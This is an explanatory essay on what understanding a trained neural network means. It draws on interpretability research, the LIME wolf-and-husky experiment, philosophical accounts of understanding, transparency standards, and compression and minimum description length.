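# What it means to understand a learned system: short explanations, trained networks, brains and distillation

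## Why is full access to a trained network not the same as understanding it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such networks sort photographs, play board games and produce text. Both artificial networks and brains are learned systems, meaning that their abilities come mainly from data or experience. Understanding a brain is slow work because nobody can observe more than a fraction of what goes on in one. The builders of an artificial network can observe everything in it, yet many of them still say they do not understand it.

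Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the code for a network that can learn to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, and that students who are taught this code come away really understanding it. Training then produces millions of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can read each of them and compute every intermediate step. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, or how a network that plays Go prefers one move to another, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

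Seven years later, specialists still describe the situation in much the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. It uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

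### Networks, weights and training

The units of a network are called neurons, though each one is only a small calculation. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, which goes on to the next neurons. If the inputs were 0.2 and 0.9, the sum would be −0.5 and the neuron would pass on zero. So one neuron can excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

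Neurons are arranged in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the pixel values, and the last layer gives one number for each possible label. The label with the highest number is the answer. *Rational Animations intro to mechanistic interpretability* explains that InceptionV1, a 2014 Google model that researchers have spent thousands of hours on, has 1,000 possible labels, including "sandal".

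Before training, the weights are random and the answers are no better than guesses. At each training step the computer feeds the network labelled photographs, measures how far the output lies from the correct labels, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, with θ for the weights, L for the error and η for the size of the step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

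The gradient, ∇L, gives for each weight the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. If a weight is 2.0, its rate is 3 and η is 0.1, the new weight is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. The computer repeats this many times and then stops, and the network with its weights fixed is the trained network. No one decides during this process that a particular neuron should detect ears.

People do choose the training recipe. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) divide it into an architecture (which neurons feed into which), a set of data, a task (the measure of error) and a learning rule (the formula above, with its starting weights and settings). They point out that none of this is hidden, and that a researcher can record every weight, gradient and activation (the number a neuron passes on) at every moment of training. The networks are hard to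 understand, in their view, because the ingredients interact in ways that simple mathematics does not describe well, and because nobody has a simple description of the data. "Black box" is therefore a poor name for these systems, since people can see inside them but cannot make sense of what they see.

### Record, prediction, explanation, understanding

Talk of understanding a system runs together several things that a person may have. Take the lift in an office building.

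The owner of a building with a lift has a complete record of the lift if she keeps its wiring diagram and a log of the state of every switch, even if she can't read the diagram. The porter has never seen the diagram, but he can predict what the lift will do. He knows that the left-hand car comes first before nine in the morning, and he is nearly always right. One of the tenants can explain one behaviour, which may be all he knows about the lift: an empty car always goes back to the ground floor because the installer set a timer. The maintenance engineer understands the whole lift. She can say what it will do after a power cut or with a broken sensor, trace a fault to its cause, and build another lift that works the same way.

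Anyone with full access to a trained network has a complete record of it and can run a copy on a photograph to get its output. But this gives a person the output without her having predicted it herself. She also can't test every possible picture, since even a picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. To predict what sort of picture the network will get wrong, she needs to know something about the network that also applies to pictures she hasn't tried.

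Having a network's weights does not by itself settle what its neurons detect, as the history of one neuron in InceptionV1 shows. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they denied that it was picking up something that cats and cars share. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, retracted this in an essay that thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. He describes opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, asking himself for once what one thing they might all show, and seeing a V shape. The neuron also fires for pool tables but not for the face of a dobermann, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Two weeks later Cammarata softened the claim. Head Topics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box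 Assumptions* that his revised essay has the neuron detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. He may or may not be right, but his interpretation changed while the weights, which he had throughout, stayed the same.

Researchers have explained some single behaviours of networks, so the claim that nobody can say how a network recognises a dog needs qualifying. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 detects a dog's head. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and neurons at the end respond to heads facing either way. A non-specialist can follow this explanation, and because it describes the weights themselves, anyone who doubts it can edit them and check whether the network changes as expected.

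Lillicrap and Kording had suggested a stricter test, which is whether people can write a powerful network directly, without training it. They thought a good language for describing trained networks would make this possible. Olah and colleagues did it for one small part of a vision model. They worked out how certain neurons detect curved lines, set all the weights for the job by hand, and got something that behaved much like the original. Nobody had done this for a whole image classifier, and even the curve detectors had many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand. They said they had only begun to understand that one model.

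Explaining more and more parts of a network may not add up to understanding the whole. In a 2018 experiment, DeepMind researchers deleted neurons, singly and in groups, and measured how much worse the network did. Neurons with an obvious meaning, such as those that respond only to images of cats, mattered no more than neurons whose activity made no sense to anyone. So a person who has explained the readable neurons cannot assume that those neurons matter most to the network's performance.

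Cammarata would reply that nearly all neurons are readable. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, he puts the share at roughly 90% of the units he counted. He calls that audit preliminary, and thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center goes much further, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, as reported by MIT Technology Review and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

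The figures of ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent can both be right, because Cammarata counts the units that somebody can name. A name describes when a neuron fires, but not what the rest of the network does with the result, so someone could name every neuron and still not know why the network behaves as it does. Nanda has the same worry, since a neuron for pointed objects might serve a quite different purpose when it fires together with another.

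### The recipe, the network and the domain

People also disagree partly because they have different objects in mind. In *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, Yarkoni is surprised by the complaint that nobody understands neural networks, because he often hears it from people who demonstrably understand an enormous amount about them. He has a point if the object is the training recipe, but Barez and colleagues are talking about the trained network, and their complaint is valid there. A third possible object is the target domain, which is whatever the network deals with, such as chess, photographs or the orbits of planets.

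Understanding chess, knowing how a chess-playing network was trained, and knowing what it computes are three different things. A grandmaster who has never written code understands chess but may have no idea how AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess-playing system, got its weights or what they compute. An engineer who knows AlphaZero's training recipe by heart may play chess badly. A researcher could have traced how a group of AlphaZero's neurons registers a threat to the king, yet play badly and never have trained a network.

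Knowledge can nevertheless pass from a trained network to people. Google DeepMind researcher Been Kim tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The grandmasters got no verbal explanation, only puzzles with positions on the board. They became better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the system's moves, though how completely is hard to judge. They learned about chess, but they could not have said afterwards which weights produce the moves, and they did not need to for their purposes.

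The transfer can also fail. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that no physicist can understand. He finds this unacceptable because, for him, the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. A physicist given such a solution would have a complete and correct answer about the domain without understanding the domain any better.

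Even the training recipe, though short, is not fully understood. A student who can write the hundred lines knows what each of them does. It is harder to explain why they produce a network that works so well on photographs that were not in its training data, and Simon and colleagues say that no unified scientific framework does so. Engineers found most of the methods by trial and error, much as people built and ran steam engines before thermodynamics explained how they worked.

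### Description length, compression and distillation

The recipe is much shorter than the trained network, a difference that Lillicrap and Kording emphasize. They argue that what they call meaningful understanding requires a compact description, at least judging by what people have understood so far.

A thing's description length is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to state it in a given language. The length depends on the language, since "the Sicilian Defence" is a complete description for a chess player, while other people need the moves.

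Compression means describing something in fewer bits by using its regularities. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, but by Lillicrap and Kording's count, a player needs only three rules to avoid losing.

Distillation means training or building a smaller system, the student, to reproduce the behavior of a larger one, the teacher. The student may be a set of human-readable rules or another network.

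Suppose that understanding a trained network means having a description of it that is far shorter than the list of its weights and still gets its behaviour right. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a description exists for networks that do difficult things. If they are right, is understanding out of reach, or does it depend on something other than brevity? If they are wrong, and somebody writes the description on a single page, does a person who memorises it understand the network? And if engineers distil a large network into a small one, but nobody can explain how the small one tells a cat from a dog either, does anyone understand the large one better?

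## What do philosophers require before they speak of understanding?

A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding seems to take more than knowing single facts, because it involves seeing how one thing bears on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Plato and Aristotle had something like this in mind when they wrote of *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge". Modern philosophers largely neglected understanding. Carl Hempel, who wrote influential work on scientific explanation in the 1960s, distrusted the notion because a bad explanation can leave people satisfied. Interest in it returned at the end of the century, and Henk de Regt later helped by separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself.

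Nearly all philosophers would say that someone who has only memorised a page does not understand what is on it. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports wide agreement that such a person cannot reason with the explanation she has memorised. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning understanding requires and whether the explanation has to be true.

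### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a bad image classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through an early layer of Inception, Google's image network, and trained a logistic regression on the activations. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

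They then showed ten photographs, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world. Twelve included the snow or the background among their guesses about what it might be using.

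Next, the students saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME divides a photograph into patches, greys out random selections of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It then looks for a simple formula that gives nearly the same outputs for pictures close to the original:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

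Here f is the classifier, x is the photograph and g is a candidate formula with one weight per patch. L measures how far g departs from f, with πₓ giving more importance to pictures close to x, and Ω penalizes complexity. Suppose the probability of "wolf" is 0.90 for the whole picture, 0.85 without the animal's head and 0.20 without the snow. The formula then gives the head a weight of 0.05 and the snow a weight of 0.70. The student sees the picture with only the highest-weighted patches visible.

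After seeing these explanations, 25 of the 27 students named the snow or the background, and only three still trusted the classifier. The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues admit. They also report no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow or the background just by looking longer. But if LIME did help, do the 25 understand the classifier?

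### Seeing how things hang together

Wayne Riggs and Jonathan Kvanvig would ask whether a student's beliefs about the classifier form a connected whole. She may believe that the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow, that the classifier responds to light backgrounds, and that it mistook this husky for a wolf. If she holds these as separate facts, she knows a good deal about the classifier, but she doesn't understand it until she sees that the choice of training photographs led to the response and the response led to the mistake. Philosophers who tie understanding to unification or compression would add that she should need few separate facts.

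Stephen Grimm thinks that what a person grasps is how some things in the world depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a map of variables joined by arrows. On a map of the wolf classifier, one arrow would run from the brightness of the background to the answer, and another from the training photographs to the classifier's sensitivity to brightness, but none would run from the animal to the answer. To grasp the map, a student must be able to imagine changing one variable and work out the consequences. For instance, if Ribeiro and colleagues had picked training photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass, the classifier would presumably take a wolf in snow for a husky.

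The difference matters when someone's beliefs are coherent but false. For example, a student's theory might be that the classifier measures the distance between the animal's eyes. Kvanvig can deny that she understands the classifier only because he also requires her beliefs to be true. Grimm needs no separate truth requirement, because nobody can grasp a dependence that doesn't exist.

### Having the right explanation

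*No Understanding without Explanation* (Strevens, 2013) defends the "simple view" that a person understands why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. Strevens takes an explanation to be a set of statements with a certain structure, such as an argument whose conclusion is the thing to be explained. To grasp the explanation, she must grasp both that the statements are true and how they fit together.

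Strevens holds that grasping an explanation takes more than knowing what it says. He imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but can't see how. This person knows everything in the explanation and still doesn't understand Kepler's laws.

Someone who has a trained network's weights is in much the same position. The pixels of the husky photograph, the weights and the rules of arithmetic together entail the answer "wolf", and a computer can quickly confirm this. She can look up every premise and knows that the conclusion follows, but she can't see how it follows. Strevens's distinction gives a precise reason why full access to a network isn't enough to understand it.

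Kareem Khalifa thinks that knowledge of a correct explanation is enough for understanding. His *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* is mainly about understanding why something is so, such as why the sky is blue. He grants that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists use the same ones whenever they test a hypothesis and discard its rivals. A student would have to compare the snow explanation with others, such as fur colour, and have grounds for rejecting them. A single husky in snow classified as a wolf gives little reason to reject fur colour, since that husky may also have had unusual fur.

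Philosophers disagree about how much an explanation must contain to provide understanding. In Bradford Skow's example, someone knows that a piece of litmus paper turned red because it was in acid, but she doesn't understand why it turned red, since she has no idea how acid does this. "Because of the snow" seems to be the same sort of answer. Grimm replies that Skow's standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few of them know the chemistry.

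Both may be right, but about different claims. Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding (of why or how something is the case) from objectual understanding (of a whole subject or thing). The 25 students have a good claim to understand why the classifier labelled this husky a wolf. Their claim to understand the classifier itself is much weaker, because nothing they saw showed how it gets from a bright patch to the word "wolf".

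### What a person can do

A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict what changing a part will do. Catherine Elgin, de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld all stress such abilities. For Wilkenfeld, understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one can alter to draw new and useful inferences. A student who understood the classifier in this way would imagine a lawn in place of the snow and infer that the classifier's output would be "husky".

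Alison Hills argues that understanding requires cognitive control of an explanation. A person can accept a "because" sentence on someone's word while barely grasping how the reason explains the claim. To understand it, they must be able to give the explanation in their own words and draw the right conclusion when the facts are slightly different.

De Regt calls a theory intelligible to a person if she can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* describes his view as pragmatic and flexible about context, so a theory may be intelligible to one scientist and not to another. Almost anyone can use the rule "light background, therefore wolf" to predict a classifier's output, but few people, even among those who built the classifier, could do so from a list of its weights.

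According to Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, a person who understands must also be able to use the explanation to form sensible intentions. A park ranger who understood the wolf classifier would not rely on it when there is snow on the ground. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, 25 of 27 students named the snow or the background and three still trusted the classifier, so at least one student did both. This student may have expected to meet wolves only in snow. If not, the student had the right explanation but drew the wrong practical conclusion from it, which neither Smith nor Hills would call understanding.

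Not every useful ability amounts to understanding, though. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues took a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. It scored 94.0% on posts from its own collection but 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on accidental features such as the word "Posting" in the headers. They showed its most influential words to online workers with no training in machine learning, who crossed out those that seemed unrelated to religion. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers used their understanding of the target domain, religion, to improve a learned system without learning how it computes anything.

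Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* argues that understanding requires skills rather than mere abilities. Skills are specific to a task, and people learn them and have some control over when they use them. Good eyesight is an ability, but sharper eyes don't give someone more understanding, just as being in an archive doesn't give someone an understanding of history. A radiologist who has learned to spot tumours does understand something, even if she can't explain her method.

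### Where the verdicts differ

A journalist might have read that the classifier relies on snow, and be able to repeat this, without ever having thought about how it would label a husky on a ski slope. Hills would say that she doesn't understand. Other philosophers would say that she understands a little, because they count even bare knowledge of a cause as some understanding.

A zookeeper has watched the classifier sort thousands of photographs. She can nearly always predict its answer and how a change to the picture would alter it, but she can't say what she bases her predictions on. Linda Zagzebski, who links understanding to being able to give reasons, would deny that she understands the classifier, and so would Hills. Strevens could say that she does understand it. He discusses a man who learns from an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.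 When others ask him why, he can only show them the orrery. Strevens thinks this man grasps an explanation that he can't put into words.

The last case involves luck. A prankster who has never examined the classifier writes a fake report saying that it relies on light backgrounds, and he happens to be right. A student believes the report and works out all the consequences correctly. Kvanvig could say that she understands, since her beliefs are true, connected and in line with her evidence. Grimm and Khalifa would deny this, because they hold understanding to the same standards as knowledge. Duncan Pritchard would deny it too, although he would accept that a student understands if she had happened to pick the one honest report from a pile of fakes.

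Someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier would get better advice from the prankster's victim than from the journalist. It is harder to say whether the victim should advise on the next classifier, because she got this one right by trusting a source that will usually be wrong.

### Can a false model give understanding?

The picture that changed the students' minds doesn't describe what the classifier computes. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) makes this point about LIME and medical diagnosis. LIME shows a doctor a short list of symptoms, such as sneezing and headache, but the system combines hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and uses no such list. The wolf classifier has no list of patches either. Taken literally, LIME's formula is a false account of the computation, though it may fit the outputs well for images close to one photograph.

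Scientists routinely use false models. The ideal gas law leaves out the long-range forces between molecules, and economists write about perfectly rational buyers. Elgin concludes from such models that understanding doesn't require truth. She compares them to a paint sample that is slightly off from jonquil yellow but still shows the customer what the colour is like. In the same way, a model can show some features of a thing while misrepresenting others.

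Strevens distinguishes what an idealised model literally says from its explanatory content, the facts that must hold for it to explain anything. When physicists set the long-range forces to zero to explain Boyle's law (that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks), they are in effect claiming that these forces make no difference to whether the law holds approximately. That claim is true, so the explanation is correct. Creationists who explain the Grand Canyon by a single great flood can't defend their explanation this way. They may grasp every step of it, but Strevens grants them understanding only in a narrow sense that ignores whether the explanation is true. He adds that people can also understand a false theory, as historians understand the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. So a student could understand the eye-distance theory perfectly without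 understanding the classifier.

Khalifa's position is stricter about false models. If understanding is knowledge of a correct explanation, then accepting a false model at face value falls short of understanding, because nobody can know what is false. At best, the model leads a person to true statements that she can then know.

In the sentence "the classifier goes by the snow and ignores the animal", the second half is an idealisation of the sort that Strevens allows. The 60 extra photographs support it, since the animal's colour, position and pose made no difference. The first half is slightly wrong, because light backgrounds count as well. By Ribeiro and colleagues' description, the classifier should answer "wolf" for a husky on a pale beach, but a student who thinks it looks for snow would expect "husky". The evaluators in their experiment accepted "snow", "background" or anything equivalent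 as correct, so the experiment can't show how many students would have predicted this answer.

Elgin could say that "snow" is close enough to the truth to help us understand the classifier's behaviour. Strevens would call it a correct explanation of how the classifier labelled the husky in the snow, but an incorrect account of the classifier as a whole. His view is more useful for trained networks because it turns each simplification into a testable claim that what the explanation leaves out makes no difference to the behaviour it explains.

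### Standards for machines

Computer scientists have their own standards, which they mostly apply to the system and not to the person. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what that meant, and he separated several meanings of the term.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree may be less simulatable than a compact neural network. The wolf classifier is not simulatable because of the Inception layers at the front. Simulatability is also very different from intelligibility in de Regt's sense, which requires a person to foresee the result without doing the calculations. A clerk could do every calculation without noticing the role of snow.

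Decomposability means that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Some computer scientists call this "intelligibility", which can be confusing. The wolf classifier is not decomposable either, since its inputs are activations with no everyday meaning. Lipton warns against relying on this standard even where a model meets it, because a readable weight can easily mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

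Lipton's term "algorithmic transparency" concerns the training method. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge on a single solution. The last stage of the wolf classifier is a linear model, but such a proof would not have revealed that the classifier relied on snow.

These distinctions are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by them and limits the depth of decision trees to keep the trees simulatable. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges the distinctions as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

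Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency and holds that a person can have any one without the others, so they don't nest in this way. Functional transparency is knowing which rule the system follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the data. LIME gives a degree of functional transparency for a single decision. Knowing how the weights turn brightness into "wolf" would take structural transparency, which is close to what Skow wanted for the litmus paper. Knowing that all the training wolves stood in snow falls under run transparency. Creel puts a similar discovery in that category. Google researchers had a network generate pictures of dumbbells and found arms attached to them, probably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting the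 dumbbells.

Creel also objects to simulatability. Working through one path from input to output isn't enough, because that path might be the easiest in the program, such as one that immediately produces an error message. Even working through every path would be a poor substitute for knowing how the parts are related. Her argument supports Grimm's emphasis on dependence. It also applies to the students, who saw explanations for ten photographs and had to guess about the rest.

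*Transparency as Answerability* (2026), discussing Creel, notes that the kind of transparency a person needs depends on the task. The rule is enough for the ranger, but whoever has to repair the classifier needs to know about the 20 photographs.

### What a test can reach

The ability to answer what-if questions is the easiest to test from outside. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* describes understanding as a lasting ability that consists of knowledge of what depends on what and is shown by correct inferences. An examiner could ask a student what the classifier will answer for a picture of a husky on a beach, a wolf on dark rock, or an empty snowfield. The pictures must be new to the student, or she could answer from memory. To test for intelligibility, the examiner would also take away the computer and set a time limit.

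*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) puts two of Lipton's standards into this form. To measure simulatability, the researchers had people answer multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. To measure decomposability, they asked how the formula behaves when one variable moves within a range. This what-if question turns a standard that originally described a property of models into a test of what people can do.

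Whether an explanation is correct depends on the system, not on how fluently the student gives it. To check it, someone has to change the background of a picture, keep the animal the same and see what the classifier outputs. An interview can test Khalifa's further requirement, since the student can say which rival explanations she considered and why she rejected them. An interview would be unfair to the zookeeper, who needs a test with pictures.

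Two requirements are hard to treat this way. One is that the person did not come by the right explanation through luck. The prankster's victim would give the same answers about the classifier as a student who had studied it carefully, so an examiner who cares about luck has to find out where each of them got her explanation. The other is grasping, which Strevens described in 2013 as a direct apprehension by the mind, adding that he had no theory of what it is. If nothing more can be said about grasping, an examiner can only observe its effects. But Stuart reports that Strevens has since explained it as a kind of ability, which would make it something a person can show.

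## Is understanding the same thing as compression?

Someone who learns that the wolf classifier relies on the background can replace a long list of its answers with one sentence. Some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers think understanding always works this way, and a few hold that understanding something is the same as compressing it. If so, we could tell which of two people understands a network better by counting the bits each has to remember.

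### Counting the bits

In the 1960s the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave an exact meaning to the idea of a shortest description. Choose a programming language U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a million symbols that alternate between 0 and 1 has low complexity, since a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

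No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program under a billion bits can print.

Statisticians who want actual numbers therefore use minimum description length, or MDL, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. They choose a family of models in advance and look for the model M that makes the total L(M) + L(D|M) as small as possible. L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state the model, and L(D|M) is the number it takes to state the data D to someone who already has the model. The model compresses the data only if

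L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the data written out in full.

Suppose the data are 1,000 zeros and ones, and each symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. Written out, they cost 1,000 bits. Someone who knows the rule expects repeats, so she can use a short code for a repeat and a long one for a change. By a result of Claude Shannon's, an event with probability p costs −log₂ p bits in the best possible code. A repeat then costs about 0.15 bits and a change about 3.32 bits (fractions are possible because the code handles many symbols together). With some 900 repeats and 100 changes, the sequence costs

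900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.32 ≈ 469 bits

and one more bit for the first symbol makes 470. She also has to state the rule. If that takes 50 bits, the total is 520 instead of 1,000.

A lookup table that lists all 1,000 symbols doesn't compress the data. L(D|M) is zero because the table already contains every symbol, but L(M) is 1,000 bits. The table also doesn't help predict symbol 1,001, which someone with the rule will predict correctly nine times out of ten. For a sequence of 2,000 symbols, the table doubles in length, while the rule stays at 50 bits. For a sequence of only 50 symbols, the rule doesn't save any space, since it is as long as the data.

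### From fewer laws to fewer bits

Philosophers of science had a similar idea before anyone in their field measured it in bits. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation. In 1981, Philip Kitcher emphasized the reuse of a few patterns of reasoning instead. A physicist who derives the path of a cannonball and the orbit of a planet from the same laws has unified them, and has one thing to accept instead of two.

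The mathematician Gregory Chaitin equated the two in 2006, writing "Comprehension is compression!" Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss this passage in *Why We Care About Understanding* and find the same idea among people who build language models. Ilya Sutskever, a leading designer of such models, argues that to predict the culprit's name in a detective story, a network needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot, and can't just guess "the butler".

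Daniel Wilkenfeld brought the idea that understanding is compression into the philosophy of understanding in 2018. His earlier account relied on a person's ability to alter her mental representations. But someone could fix every slip in a proof by having memorised a procedure that produces large stretches of it, and the account had no clear way to deny that she understands the proof. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that she lacks a short description from which she can generate the rest.

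### The logician and the student with a good memory

Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands an object in a given context better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description.

The object of understanding can be anything, such as an event, a person, a painting or a proof. The context determines which information is useful. The fonts in a logic textbook are strictly speaking information about logic, but they don't matter in an exam. The context also sets the standard for understanding. Wilkenfeld understands logic compared with his students, but perhaps not when he is competing for a job with Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians.

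On Wilkenfeld's account, a person who understands something has a representation of it in her head and a process for unpacking it. She also needs some idea of which information matters, because otherwise someone who could only recite everything she knows would count as understanding best. Wilkenfeld requires the representation to be accurate, though he would drop this requirement if Elgin were right that false models can provide understanding. He also wants it to be short, as measured by minimum description length (MDL).

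Wilkenfeld illustrates the definition with a soundness proof, which shows that the rules of a logical system never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. When he was a graduate student, another student memorised such a proof so that he could write it down quickly in an exam. If that student had forgotten a single step, even a trivial one, he would have been stuck. An experienced logician probably couldn't recite the proof. She remembers the rules of the system and the general plan, an induction on the length of proofs, and works out the details as she goes. She would get stuck too if she forgot the rules or how induction works, but she can work out far more from what she remembers.

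Wilkenfeld rejects the objection that the logician simply has more useful knowledge and that compression has nothing to do with it. He replies that understanding lets people apply what they have to new cases, so it matters how much a person can produce from what she stores. The ratio between the two is a measure of compression. A good memory doesn't count against understanding in his account. He knows the multiplication table up to twelve by heart, but he understands multiplication because he also knows how to get any product by repeated addition.

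The definition sets no condition on where the representation came from, so Wilkenfeld, like Kvanvig, allows understanding by luck. The student who believed the prankster's fake report about the classifier understands the classifier as well as one who studied it carefully, if both can generate the same information from equally short descriptions.

Another consequence, which is harder to accept, is that fitting random error can count as understanding. Suppose that 22 measurements lie roughly along a parabola, with some random error. A polynomial of degree ten can follow the errors too, and may take fewer bits than the parabola plus a list of 22 errors. Wilkenfeld concedes that the polynomial provides more understanding for someone who wants to understand only these 22 points. The parabola is better for anyone who cares about the next measurement. But the errors are random, so there is nothing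 in them to understand, even for someone who will never take another measurement. This suggests that understanding depends on whether a description captures how the thing behaves, and that the saving in bits is only a sign of this.

### Compression as a by-product

Queloz and Beckmann say that understanding a domain means having a mental model that preserves the relations between its parts well enough for prediction and compression. A person with such a model doesn't need to store what she can predict, so they see compression as a consequence of understanding and call it the "representational shadow" of understanding.

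They arrive at this by asking why people have a concept of understanding. Everyone depends on pilots, doctors and teachers whose past performance they have mostly not seen, and people who do well under routine conditions may still fail in an emergency. It is quicker to ask a doctor to explain something or answer a what-if question than to observe her performance. They hypothesize that people talk of understanding because it is a convenient sign of competence that will hold up in new situations, which helps them decide whom to trust and learn from.

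A mental model that is to serve these purposes comes under four pressures. The first, predictivity, favours whatever model gives the most accurate expectations, however complicated. The second favours models that people can store and manipulate in their heads, because memory and attention are limited. This rules out enormous models, but it doesn't explain why people want three laws of planetary motion and not thirty. Queloz and Beckmann explain this by two social pressures. A few general principles work best both for an expert, who has to demonstrate her understanding quickly if strangers are to trust her, and for a teacher, who has to get hers across in conversation, where people can convey very little information at a time.

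They put the pressures into a formula, in which a person looks for the model that minimises

L(D_future | M) + λ · L(M)

The first term measures how much future events will surprise her, and the second measures how long the model is. λ is the weight she gives to simplicity. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set it high, while an ethnographer who wants to describe one village faithfully may set it low. Nobody has data from the future, so people use past data and risk fitting patterns that arose by chance. With past data and λ = 1, the formula is MDL.

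Astronomy is their main example. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades with unprecedented precision, but his catalogue was a thick book of coordinates without the pattern behind them. Kepler found three laws: each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a line from the Sun to the planet covers the same area every day, and planets with larger orbits take longer to go round. With these laws, a few numbers per planet, such as the size of its ellipse and how elongated it is, are enough to work out the rest of its path. Kepler couldn't explain why the planets follow these laws. Newton could, using laws of motion and gravitation that are not obviously shorter than Kepler's but also cover moons, comets and tides.

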